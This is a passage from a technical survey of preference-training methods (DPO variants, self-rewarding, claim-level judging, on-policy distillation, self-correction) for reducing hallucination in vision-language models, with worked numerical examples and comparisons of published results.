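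The target model writes both responses in Calibrated Self-Rewarding, yet these pairs differ most. Two responses can both be typical of a model and still be very unlike each other. VaPR makes the two responses more similar, which is separate from how probable either one is. A small length cue remains, since VaPR's rejected response is longer in 79% of pairs, though by only about one token on average.

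During DPO on POVID's data, the share of pairs the model ranked correctly soon reached 100%. On VaPR's data, it rose gradually and didn't level off at 100%. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the differences in style and length within POVID's pairs. That is plausible, though the errors GPT-4V inserted may have been easier to recognise. Pairs can also be too similar. In SIMA, another data set of the target model's own responses, 20% of the pairs were duplicates, and the model's ranking accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

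Training on VaPR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of open-ended questions, from 64.8 to 76.2, compared with 70.1 for POVID. On NaturalBench, which pairs similar questions and images so that models can't do well by guessing, the score rose from 12.7 to 14.5. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the same data without preference pairs, and its scores fell on all ten benchmarks. Extra exposure to good answers therefore can't explain VaPR's gains, though it might explain some of OPA-DPO's.

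The comparison with POVID is less controlled, because VaPR has almost twice as many pairs and covers more kinds of question. The results also don't show that VaPR reduces false statements in long descriptions. The benchmarks mostly concern questions and reasoning, and the score on POPE's questions about objects fell from 85.9 to 85.4. The gains were smaller for newer models, averaging about 1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

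VaPR mainly reduces superficial differences between preferred and rejected responses. It doesn't match the errors in rejected responses to those the target model typically makes, because GPT-4o introduces them without information about that model's mistakes. A model that counts planes reliably but describes nonexistent people on the runway would learn little from the pair about planes. Since both responses usually mention the same things, the pairs also can't teach the model to include a detail it tends to omit.

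### Giving less weight to text the model wouldn't write

Rewriting pairs takes work, and a developer may have thousands of them. The developer can instead leave the text unchanged and adjust how much each pair counts in training. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for text-only models with weighted preference optimization.

They start from a thought experiment. Suppose the current model writes two responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps them only if the existing data set contains that pair and its label. After many attempts, each pair would appear in proportion to the product of its two probabilities under the model. WPO imitates the result without any sampling, by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each response. Whole-response probabilities are far too small to use, so the basic weight is the geometric mean of the response's *L* token probabilities:

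$$w(y) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big)^{1/L}$$

The method recalculates these weights during training but treats them as constants when computing the gradient. In the earlier example, the original caption with 0.8 per token has a weight of 0.80. Used as the rejected response, it gives these pair weights:

| Preferred response | Its own weight | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
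| One corrected word in 100 tokens | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Same facts, new wording | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Every token improbable (−2.0 on average) | 0.14 | 0.11 |

WPO therefore discounts a complete rewrite much more than a small correction to a long caption. The same correction lowers the weight far more in a short answer. For example, one word with a probability of 0.001 cuts the weight of a five-token answer to 0.21.

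A model is also less certain at some points in a text than at others, so even its own responses get uneven weights. To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all candidate tokens. In the earlier park example, with "frisbee" at 0.60 and "kite" at 0.01, that average is about 0.44. "Frisbee" then scores 1.4 and "kite" 0.02.

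With preference data from other models, WPO raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% under DPO to 24.4%, and Llama-3-8B's from 28.2% to 33.8%. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting them only by the preferred response did worse than plain DPO in most settings. This fits the squeezing effect, in which training against an unlikely error frees little probability for better answers. It also counts against OPA-DPO's premise that improbable preferred responses are the main problem.

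WPO's weights only approximate on-policy data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a proper correction requires dividing a response's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that wrote it. Phrases that the writing model uses often are already common in the data, and WPO does nothing to offset this. Its weights would be exactly right only if the writing model were equally likely to produce every response. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO also keeps DPO's relative objective, so it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

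WPO limits the influence of unfamiliar wording and of errors the model wouldn't make, but it doesn't make an unfamiliar correction easier to learn. If a thorough correction adds the backpack and the traffic light in GPT-4V's style, WPO gives it less weight, so the model learns less about those objects as well as less of the style.

### Giving more training to difficult pairs

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) also weight existing pairs, but by how hard it is to tell the two responses in each pair apart. They are concerned that vision-language models overfit to pairs with an obvious difference and learn too little from the rest.

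They estimate difficulty in two ways. CLIP, the image-text matching network, measures how much better the preferred response fits the picture than the rejected one does. LLaVA-1.5-7B supplies the difference between the two responses' total log-probabilities. A large gap in favour of the preferred response marks an easy pair. The method converts each gap to a score between 0 and 1, using the data set's mean and spread, and combines the two:

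$$\hat\beta = 1 + \frac{k_c}{k_c + k_m}\,\hat c + \frac{k_m}{k_c + k_m}\,\hat m$$

Here *ĉ* and *m̂* are the scores from CLIP and LLaVA, and *k*<sub>c</sub> and *k*<sub>m</sub> are how often each ranks the preferred response higher. If a pair's CLIP gap is one standard deviation above average and its LLaVA gap is average, the scores are 0.84 and 0.5. If the two scorers are equally accurate, β̂ is then 1.67. The method multiplies the pair's reward margin by β̂, so an easy pair counts as learned after a smaller change in the model.

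This gives easy pairs less weight, as Qiu and colleagues describe, but only later in training. The multiplier also enlarges the gradient, so at the start the easiest possible pair has twice the weight of the hardest. The two weights are equal when the margin, before multiplication, reaches about 0.88. At a margin of 2, the easy pair's weight is 0.04 and the hard pair's is 0.12.

DA-DPO and WPO treat outside corrections in nearly opposite ways. If GPT-4V rewrites a caption into one that LLaVA-1.5 assigns low probability to, and the rejected response is LLaVA-1.5's own, LLaVA's score marks the pair as hard. DA-DPO then trains on the pair for longer, while WPO gives it little weight. The total log-probability also depends on length, so a pair can look hard only because the preferred response is longer.

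Most of the experiments used BPO, a data set of 180,000 pairs whose rejected responses come from weakening the image or having a language model insert errors.

| AMBER hallucination rate | Before training | DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.9% | 45.7% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4% | 59.0% | 51.8% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage was only one point lower with DA-DPO than with DPO. Its score on SEED-Bench, a test of general visual understanding, fell from 66.1 to 57.8 after DPO but only to 64.8 after DA-DPO. DA-DPO also led to less hallucination than DPO when the preference pairs were made in other ways. The hallucination rate was 29.7% instead of 34.5% after training on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, and 27.6% instead of 33.7% after training on human preferences from LLaVA-RLHF.

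Part of the effect may come simply from a higher average β. The scores average about 0.5, so β̂ averages about 1.5, which raises the base β of 0.2 to roughly 0.3 for a typical pair. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which could by itself protect its general abilities. But difficulty also seems to matter. When the researchers changed which models did the scoring, the hallucination rate ranged from 25.5% to 31.8%, although the average β should have stayed about the same.

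In an experiment more directly relevant to the mismatch, they sorted the BPO pairs by LLaVA's score, split them into quarters and trained a separate model on each with plain DPO. The model trained on the hardest quarter, where the preferred response was least probable compared with the rejected one, had a hallucination rate of 35.4%, while the other three had rates between 30.5% and 32.4%. This is consistent with improbable preferred responses being harder to learn from. But Qiu and colleagues attribute weak results from the hardest pairs to noise, such as "rejected" answers that are actually correct. The hardest quarter may also contain more of the longer preferred responses.

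DA-DPO reduces the influence of obvious differences between responses, including differences in style and length, but doesn't change the responses themselves. It also doesn't distinguish between the reasons a pair is hard. A pair may be hard because the model needs more practice at naming a traffic light it can see, or because the correction names a bottle the model can't see, and both pairs receive the same extended training.

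### Supplying outside information instead of outside text

A stronger model can also supply visual information without writing any of the training text. In ViPSy (vision-driven preference synthesis), which Nam and Jeong published in June 2026, the target model writes both the preferred and the rejected response. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger vision-language model, supplies a list of visible objects and later chooses the pair.

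The target model first writes eight captions of a photograph, and an image generator turns each caption into a new picture. Qwen2.5-VL-72B compares each generated picture with the photograph, notes the objects they share, and combines these notes into a short visual cue. The target model then writes eight descriptions of the photograph with this cue in its prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-72B picks the most and least accurate as the preferred and rejected responses. DPO trains the target model on these two responses with the original prompt and photograph but not the cue, so the model has to learn to describe the photograph without it.

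Training on 7,000 such pairs cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.8% to 9.6%. Nam and Jeong then kept the cues and had other models write the descriptions.

| Model that wrote both responses | Cue | AMBER hallucination rate | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (the target model) | Yes | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No | 19.7% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Yes | 18.5% | 21.6% |
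| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 24.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Yes | 25.6% | 29.6% |

This is one of the clearest signs from experiments on vision-language models that the writer of the training text matters. The outside writers had the same cues and are more capable than LLaVA-1.5-7B, but training on their text worked much less well. On Object HalBench, it worked worse than training on text the target model wrote without any cue.

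The experiment changes both responses at once, so it can't show whether unfamiliar preferred text or unfamiliar errors caused the harm. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes. The least accurate of eight descriptions from GPT-5 mini may contain no hallucination, in which case the target model can learn little from the pair. Newer target models also gained less from ViPSy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's AMBER rate fell from 26.4% to 23.3%, and InternVL3.5-8B's from 24.6% to 17.3%.

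ViPSy narrows the gap in wording and in kinds of error because the target model supplies both. It also narrows the gap in content but doesn't close it. The target model uses the cue to write a description, so that description may be less probable without the cue, just as a self-correction depends on its list of errors. The cue also favours what the model already tends to mention. If none of the model's eight captions includes the bottle on the park bench, nothing in the captions prompts the image generator to draw one, and the bottle is unlikely to appear among the shared objects.

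## Methods in which the model writes both responses

ViPSy takes the wording of both responses from the target model but needs a model about ten times the target's size to list what is in the picture. In other methods, which need less outside help, the target model writes several responses to the same image and prompt, a judge scores them, and DPO trains on a high-scoring response and a low-scoring one. Both responses are therefore on-policy, and these methods differ mainly in the judge.

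### Calibrated Self-Rewarding

In plain self-rewarding, the target model judges its own responses. LLaVA-1.5 writes two responses, then receives both in a new prompt and picks the better one. Zhou and colleagues worried that a model that relies on language habits when writing would also rely on them when judging, so their method, Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), adds a score from CLIP.

The model builds its responses one sentence at a time through beam search, which keeps several unfinished texts and extends each of them. After every sentence *s*, the method computes two scores. *R*<sub>T</sub> is the model's own probability for the sentence. *R*<sub>I</sub> is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence, multiplied by 100 and never below zero:

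$$R_T(s) = \prod_{i} \pi(s_i \mid x, m, s_{<i}), \qquad R_I(s) = \max\big(100\cos(\mathcal{F}_I(m), \mathcal{F}_T(s)),\, 0\big)$$

$$R(s) = \lambda\, R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\, R_T(s), \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

The search keeps both the best and the worst sentences, so it ends with some complete responses that score well and some that score badly. The response with the highest total sentence score becomes the preferred one, and the one with the lowest total becomes the rejected one.

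Zhou and colleagues used about 13,000 images and prompts from LLaVA's fine-tuning data. After each round of DPO, the updated model wrote new responses to the same prompts and served as the reference model for the next round. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results after three rounds, alongside its results after other kinds of preference training.

| Training | Captions with an absent object (CHAIRs) | LLaVA-in-the-Wild score |
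|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 63.4 |
| VLFeedback | 40.3% | 62.1 |
| Human preferences from LLaVA-RLHF | 38.7% | 63.7 |
| POVID | 35.2% | 68.7 |
| RLHF-V | 29.7% | 65.4 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 24.0% | 61.2 |
| CSR, one round | 26.6% | 69.7 |
| CSR, three rounds | 21.0% | 71.1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that self-written preferences suit the target model better than outside ones. The table only weakly supports this, because the data sets differ in much more than who wrote them. CSR trained on detailed descriptions of COCO photographs, the task CHAIR tests, while VLFeedback mixes instructions from many sources. The VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF rows also come from a single round of training, and after one round CSR's lead over RLHF-V is 3.1 points instead of 8.7.

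Plain self-rewarding used the same images and prompts as CSR, so that comparison is cleaner. Training the model on its own samples, which it judged itself, halved the hallucination rate even without CLIP. Adding CLIP lowered CHAIRs by a further 3 points for the smaller model and 9 for the 13-billion-parameter one (from 37.0% to 28.0%). CLIP seems to matter more for open-ended questions, where plain self-rewarding made LLaVA-1.5-7B slightly worse. The benefit also depends on the starting model. Three rounds of CSR lowered the CHAIRs score of another model, Vila-7B, only from 31.0% to 28.0%.

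### What the CLIP score contributes

As printed, the formula gives the model's own probability almost no effect on the total. For a sentence of 15 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, *R*<sub>T</sub> is 0.035, which adds 0.0035 to the total, while a CLIP cosine of 0.25 adds 22.5. Even a sentence with a probability of 1 would gain only 0.1, about as much as a rise of 0.001 in the cosine would add.

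CSR's ablation doesn't fit such a formula. Zhou and colleagues averaged LLaVA-1.5-7B's results over all their benchmarks, on a scale where higher is better.

| Score used to choose the pairs | Average result |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.61 |
| The model's own probability | 68.46 |
| CLIP | 67.49 |
| Both | 72.39 |

The experiments probably put the two scores on a similar scale in a way the printed formula omits. Under that formula, CLIP alone and the combined score would choose nearly the same pairs, so a difference of 4.9 points would be hard to explain. The weight λ would also hardly matter, yet raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the CHAIRs score from 40.8% to 21.0%. The average rewards in the paper's appendix are around 0.5, far too low for sums of CLIP scores between 0 and 100. If the scores were on a similar scale, the ablation is reasonable evidence that each adds something,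 though more than half of the gain in the average comes from the two CHAIR measures.

Neither score can be negative, so every extra sentence raises a response's total, however little it adds. Five sentences with a CLIP score of 22 each beat four with 27 each. This didn't consistently lengthen captions. Over three rounds, the 7B model's captions became a little shorter, while the 13B model's grew from 90 to 108.

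Zhou and colleagues also offer a theorem, which replaces pixels and words with vectors of numbers. The model's typical response is a weighted sum of the image and the prompt, *V*<sub>1</sub>*m* + *V*<sub>2</sub>*x*. They assume that the true answer depends mainly on the image and the model's answer mainly on the prompt. The response with the best combined score is then

$$y_w = V_1 m + V_2 x + c\,UU^{\top} m$$

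where *UU*<sup>⊤</sup>*m* is the part of the image that CLIP captures and *c* grows with the weight on CLIP's score. The preferred response is the model's usual one with extra image content added. The theorem states that for some weight on CLIP, a model trained on such responses predicts the truth better than one trained without CLIP.

The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, since adding CLIP's signal should help if a model underuses the image and CLIP captures what the model misses. The theorem also reverses the notation, so that λ = 1 means no CLIP score, whereas in the scoring formula it means CLIP alone. The reversal doesn't affect the argument, but the theorem's "λ < 1" doesn't support choosing 0.9.

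*UU*<sup>⊤</sup>*m* is the important part for image details. Zhou and colleagues chose a CLIP encoder for the judge that matches LLaVA-1.5's own, so if that encoder loses a detail, such as a small bottle on a park bench, the judge lacks it too.

Their direct evidence that CSR makes the model attend to the picture is a set of attention maps for one photograph of a bus. After CSR, some image vectors receive more attention than in the original LLaVA-1.5 or after plain self-rewarding, and the model relies less on the preceding text. But the CSR caption is a little over half as long as the original model's, and Jung and colleagues found that attention to the image falls as a caption grows, so length alone could produce part of the difference. The CSR caption gives the destination on the front of the bus, which the other two leave out, but doesn't mention the people standing nearby, whom both of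 the others describe.

CLIP's scores for both the preferred and rejected responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B also rose over the rounds. The increase shows that training worked as designed, but it isn't independent evidence of better perception, because CLIP had helped choose the training pairs.

### Judging one claim at a time

CLIP gives a whole sentence one score, so a sentence with five correct objects and one invented one can still score well. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to judge one claim at a time. The target model first writes several responses to the same prompt, with only the random seed changed. A language model then splits each response into separate claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question for the judge.

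One question from the park caption would be "Is the dog jumping for a frisbee?" Given the photograph, the judge outputs a probability for "yes" and one for "no". If "no" is more probable, the claim counts as wrong. Each wrong claim lowers a response's score by one, starting from zero, and any two responses with different scores can form a pair. The method keeps at most two pairs per prompt and drops some pairs whose preferred response is very short, until the preferred and rejected responses differ in length by less than a word on average.

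In each of four rounds, the updated model writes responses to 4,000 new prompts. LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model, judged the responses of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions on Object HalBench that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, below LLaVA-NeXT's own 12.6%. But when people checked 146 responses to a mixture of prompts, they still found hallucinations in 44.5% of them, down from 67.1%. A second model, OmniLMM-12B, judged its own responses, and its rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

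Yu, Zhang and colleagues also varied the judging while the target model went on writing both responses.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs whose label people accepted | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, judged claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, smaller judge (OmniLMM-12B) | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, one overall score per response | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| VLFeedback, judged by GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% |

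Training achieved almost nothing when each response received one overall score, even though both responses in every pair were on-policy. Labeling the responses is evidently harder than writing them. In the second and fourth rows, where the labels are of similar quality, the model's own text did somewhat better than text from 12 other models.

Other results in the same paper suggest that a model doesn't strictly need to train on its own responses. Pairs that OmniLMM-12B wrote and judged also reduced hallucination in four other models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. Adding pairs from HA-DPO or RLHF-V to RLAIF-V's pairs lowered hallucination further.

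OmniLMM's pairs may have transferred because it makes errors similar to LLaVA-1.5-7B's. Across the eight question types in MMHalBench, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.81. The correlations with LLaVA-1.5-7B are −0.09 for Muffin and −0.08 for the original LLaVA, which together wrote about two thirds of the responses in the public RLHF-V data. Each correlation is calculated from only eight pairs of scores, so this is weak evidence at most.

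### Requiring a response with no hallucination

In RLAIF-V, the preferred response only has to contain fewer wrong claims than the rejected one. If one caption of a park invents a frisbee and a kite and another invents only the frisbee, the second becomes the preferred response, and DPO trains the model toward it, including the invented frisbee. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* and accept a preferred response only if their judge finds no hallucination in it.

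The method's judge is a classifier built on Qwen2-VL-7B. It was trained on 8,400 responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which the text-only model DeepSeek-V3 labelled using a reference answer and a list of the objects in the image. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of held-out responses. The target model writes five responses to each prompt, and the classifier counts any with a hallucination probability above 0.5 as hallucinated. The method then pairs the cleanest response with the worst one, discarding the prompt if all five are clean or all five are hallucinated.

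There are only two rounds of training, and the first is off-policy. It prefers reference answers to the model's own hallucinated responses, mainly to make the model write at greater length. The second round uses the classifier's pairs and weights each one by

$$w = \frac{\nu^2 - 1}{(1+\nu e^{u})(1+\nu e^{-u})} + \frac{2}{\nu + 1}, \qquad \nu = 3$$

where *u* is the reward margin. The fraction is the probability of a tie in a model of paired comparisons that allows ties. The weight is 1 when the margin is zero, 0.75 at a margin of 2 in either direction, and never less than 0.5. Pairs that the model ranks confidently, rightly or wrongly, therefore count for less. DA-DPO treats hard pairs the opposite way and trains on them for longer, but Yu, Xu and colleagues suspect that many of them carry wrong labels.

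On Object HalBench, the off-policy round lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 55.0% to 48.7%, and the on-policy round lowered it to 12.3%. Without the weights, the rate was 13.7%, so most of the improvement came from the pairs. Keeping the prompts that the filter normally discards nearly doubled the data but gave a worse rate, 19.0%.

This paper and RLAIF-V each include an experiment that bears directly on the mismatch. Both experiments keep the model's own rejected responses and replace only the preferred ones with outside text.

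| Pairs | Preferred responses by the target model | Preferred responses from outside |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 10.1% | 25.7% (human annotations) |
| Classifier method, unweighted | 13.7% | 24.3% (reference answers) |

Two teams, using different judges and different outside text, found that the model learned less from outside text than from its own responses, even though Yu, Zhang and colleagues consider the human annotations the better responses. WPO's results for text-only models suggested that the rejected responses matter more, but in these experiments, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench roughly doubled when only the preferred responses changed.

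The teams disagree about the reason. Yu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model learns shallow patterns such as style. Yu, Xu and colleagues argue, as Yang and colleagues do, that DPO can't make an improbable response likely. The swap changes both the style of the responses and their probability under the model, so neither experiment can distinguish the two explanations. ViPSy's results suggest that style differences within a pair don't fully explain the problem, because training also went worse when an outside model wrote both responses. The classifier experiment is also harder to interpret because the model had already learned to prefer reference answers in the first round and had less to learn from them in the second.

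Yu, Xu and colleagues support their explanation with a proof that off-policy training does not remove a model's dominant hallucination. They consider one training step that raises the probability of an outside word, and conclude that the gap between the hallucinated word and any word except the one being trained can't shrink. The inequality in the last step of the proof is reversed.

Suppose the model gives "frisbee" a probability of 0.60, "backpack" 0.30 and "bottle" 0.10, and the outside text has "bottle". One gradient step of size 1 changes these to 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. The gap between "frisbee" and "backpack" shrinks from 0.30 to 0.13, and "bottle" is now only about 0.10 behind "frisbee". The proof also leaves out the rejected response, through which DPO would directly lower the probability of "frisbee", so the support for on-policy pairs comes from the experiments.

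### Rejected responses from damaged images

Two methods from 2024, SeVa and STIC, don't use a judge. SeVa gives the target model a photograph and a distorted copy, and labels the response to the intact photograph as preferred. STIC gets its preferred response with a careful step-by-step prompt, and its rejected response from a corrupted image or a misleading prompt. In both methods, as in the second stage of POVID, the model itself makes the mistakes in the rejected responses.

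The preference label is right only if damaging the image makes the response worse, and nothing checks the preferred response for errors. If the model describes a frisbee that isn't in the clean park photograph, training can reinforce that error. The rejected response may also contain errors that the model makes only with damaged images. Those errors are already unlikely with the clean image, so training against them does little to make better responses more likely.

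### Online reinforcement learning

The methods so far train on one batch of responses at a time, whereas online reinforcement learning keeps sampling new ones. In its basic form, it changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)\big]$$

where *r* is the judge's reward and *b* is roughly the average reward for the prompt. A response that beats the average becomes more probable and one that falls short becomes less probable. PPO adds limits on how far each update can go. The model generates every text in this formula, so the only outside contribution is the number *r*.

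ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using this approach for a commercial vision-language model. For general requests, people compare several responses sampled from the company's own best models, rate them on a five-point scale, and choose the one that needs the least editing to correct or improve. The company uses these judgements to train a reward model, itself a vision-language model, to pick the better of two responses. The reward model receives each pair in both orders, because such models can favour whichever response comes first.

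ByteDance Seed warns against making pairs by inserting errors into good answers, citing several earlier studies in which a reward model trained on such pairs learned to recognise the editing and then generalised poorly. Wadhawan and colleagues suspected the same shortcut in POVID's pairs, where it would affect the target model rather than a reward model. ByteDance Seed instead makes its synthetic pairs by sampling several answers to questions with known solutions and ranking them by correctness and format.

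This system still uses outside text. During PPO, the reward model compares the new response with a reference answer or the best of several earlier samples. The target model isn't trained to reproduce the reference, so the reference's wording matters much less than it would in a preference pair.

When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics problems with diagrams or tasks that ask for a box around an object, ByteDance Seed uses the result of the check as the reward. It removes science and mathematics questions that a model can answer from the text alone or from the text and a caption, so that training doesn't reward ignoring the picture. It then samples 16 answers to each remaining question and drops the question if none is correct or more than 75% are. These precautions are sensible, but they are one company's practice and don't measure how much on-policy text contributes to the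 result.

### On-policy distillation

A reward is a single number for a whole response, and it doesn't tell the model which word was wrong. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The target model, here called the student, writes a response. A stronger model, the teacher, then computes at each position what it would have written next, given the image and the student's words so far. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) gives the loss for a response of *T* tokens as

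$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{S,t} \,\|\, p_{T,t}\big)$$

where *p*<sub>S,t</sub> and *p*<sub>T,t</sub> are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The teacher's knowledge enters training without any of its text. The mismatch doesn't vanish, though, because the teacher now has to continue sentences that it would rarely have begun.

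In principle this suits details the student can see but seldom mentions, since the teacher can favour a word the student didn't choose. But the divergence weights each word by the student's own probability. Suppose an image shows a backpack and a bottle but no frisbee. The student's next-word probabilities are 0.60 for "frisbee", 0.39 for "backpack" and 0.01 for "bottle", while the teacher's are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. One gradient step of size 1 lowers the student's score for "frisbee" by 1.06, raises "backpack" by 1.00 and raises "bottle" by only 0.06. The teacher gives the two visible objects nearly equal probability, but the step raises "backpack" 16 times as much as "bottle", so the student learns to drop the frisbee faster than it learns to mention the bottle.

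Research from 2026 suggests that distillation can also teach a student the teacher's answers without teaching it to use the image as the teacher does. *Visual-Advantage On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) examined tokens for which the teacher relies heavily on fine visual detail. After standard on-policy distillation, the student's predictions for those tokens were much the same whether or not the image contained the detail, even where its output had improved. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* explains that the loss allows this because it compares only the predicted words, not the evidence behind them.

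Part of the trouble may be that few tokens depend on the image. If 5 of 100 do, the other 95 dominate the average loss. Liu, Lv and colleagues therefore average the loss separately over the image-dependent tokens and the rest. If the two averages count equally, each of those five tokens has ten times its former weight. Their method also gives more weight to whole responses that depend on the image. It beat standard on-policy distillation on every benchmark they used, and the gap was wider with a larger teacher or more data.

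*Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss into one part for the teacher's language habits and one for its visual grounding. The gradients of the two parts were nearly at right angles, so a step that brings the student closer to the teacher's way of writing neither helps nor harms its perception much. Steering training toward the visual part improved results on multimodal reasoning tasks. Those tasks don't test whether this would also make long descriptions more complete, since a reasoning question usually depends on a few details and a description on many.

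### Details that no sample mentions

Every method that chooses among the model's own responses is limited by what those responses contain. If none of the responses to the park photograph mentions the traffic light, no pair from that photograph can teach the model to mention it, however good the judge is. The chance that none mentions it depends on how often the model mentions the detail and how many responses it writes. The table assumes independent samples and uses five responses, as in the classifier method, and 16, as in ByteDance Seed's filter.

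| How often the model mentions the detail | Missing from all 5 responses | Missing from all 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of responses | 17% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 77% | 44% |
| 1% | 95% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% |

Sampling more responses helps with details the model sometimes mentions, but does little for those it almost never mentions, which an outside correction could have supplied. Preference pairs from other photographs may still help, for example if the model learns from them to describe backgrounds more fully.

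Even when a sample includes a detail, the judge may give no credit for it, because these judges mostly check for false statements. Under RLAIF-V's rule, "A dog stands beside a person" has no wrong claims and scores 0. A caption that adds the bench, the bicycle, the backpack, the bottle and the traffic light but also invents a frisbee scores −1 and can become the rejected response. The instructions for labelling the classifier's training data allow a response to leave out objects in the reference answer. Both methods slightly reduced coverage on AMBER. Separate work changes the reward to value completeness.

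Filtering can keep a model from training on the images it most consistently gets wrong. The classifier method and ByteDance Seed's filter for science and mathematics questions both discard prompts on which every sample fails. Discarding these prompts is reasonable, since they give the judge no correct response to prefer and may have faulty reference answers.

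## Methods in which the model corrects its own responses

Choosing among a model's samples doesn't help when every sample contains an error. The model can instead revise a sample, which keeps most of its wording and can produce a correct response for training that sampling might never have produced. Finding the errors is the hard part. *ESC* (2026), a paper on self-correction in vision-language models, cites evidence of a "blind spot" in which models can correct errors that someone presents to them but struggle with their own. *SC-Captioner* (2025) distinguishes intrinsic self-correction, where the model has only its own knowledge and an extra instruction, from extrinsic self-correction, where a person or another system points out the errors. AVES-DPO, the April 2026 method from Lim and colleagues, is extrinsic.

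### AVES-DPO on one caption

Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B describes the park photograph as "A dog jumps for a frisbee beside a person on a green bench. A bicycle leans against the bench." In the photograph, there is no frisbee, the dog is standing still and the bench is brown. A parser first turns the caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects in the caption (dog, frisbee, person, bench, bicycle), their attributes (the bench is green) and the relations between them (the bicycle is leaning on the bench).

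Two object detectors, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, then search the photograph for each object. If both detectors agree, the system labels the object as present or hallucinated. Here neither finds a frisbee, so the system labels it hallucinated. If one detector finds the bicycle and the other doesn't, two Qwen3-VL models with 30 and 32 billion parameters examine the photograph, and the system uses their answer if they agree. The same two models check the attributes and relations of the objects labelled present. Both reject "green" and pick "brown" from a fixed list of colours, so "brown" becomes the suggested replacement.

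The system can check only what is on these fixed lists, which contain 148 kinds of object, 38 attributes and 17 relations. The only postures are standing, sitting, lying and sleeping, so the system can't check whether the dog is jumping. For the 5,200 training pairs, it verified 19,610 objects, or nearly four per caption. It verified only 2,562 attributes, about one for every two captions, and 897 relations, about one for every six.

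LLaVA-1.5-7B next receives its own caption with the list of errors and an instruction to change nothing else. It might return "A dog jumps beside a person on a brown bench. A bicycle leans against the bench." A second prompt asks it to add visible details that the caption lacks and forbids any mention of a frisbee. If it adds a backpack, the system runs all the checks again and the caption passes. If it adds a kite, it has to try again, and after three failed attempts the system discards the example. (The 13-billion-parameter model gets five attempts.)

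The caption that passes becomes the preferred response, and the original becomes the rejected one. Lim and colleagues train on these pairs for one epoch using standard DPO with β = 0.1. The jumping dog appears in both responses, so training on the pair does nothing to correct that error.

When GPT-4o compared the two responses in 500 of these pairs, it favoured the corrected one in 87.1% of its judgements and the original in 11.3%, so roughly one label in nine may be wrong. Models also don't always correct a response well when given a list of its errors. On test captions, correction alone lowered the share that mentioned an object absent from the image from 51.4% to 40.2% for the 7B model, and from 50.4% to 25.4% for the 13B model. Failed corrections are probably less common in the 7B model's training pairs than in this test, because the system discards them.

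### The comparison with GPT-4V's corrections

The pilot study found that LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned lower probability to GPT-4V's corrections than to LLaVA's own corrections. To see whether this difference affects training, Lim and colleagues built a second set of 5,200 pairs in which GPT-4V's responses were the preferred ones. The table gives the results, along with those of a run on only 600 self-corrected pairs.

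| Preference pairs | COCO captions with an absent object (CHAIRs) | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| 5,200 with GPT-4V's responses | 38.4% | 31.7% |
| 5,200 with self-corrections | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| 600 with self-corrections | 38.6% | 23.2% |

On COCO, training on 600 self-corrected pairs helped about as much as training on 5,200 pairs from GPT-4V, and on AMBER it helped considerably more. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the match between the self-corrections and the model's own distribution.

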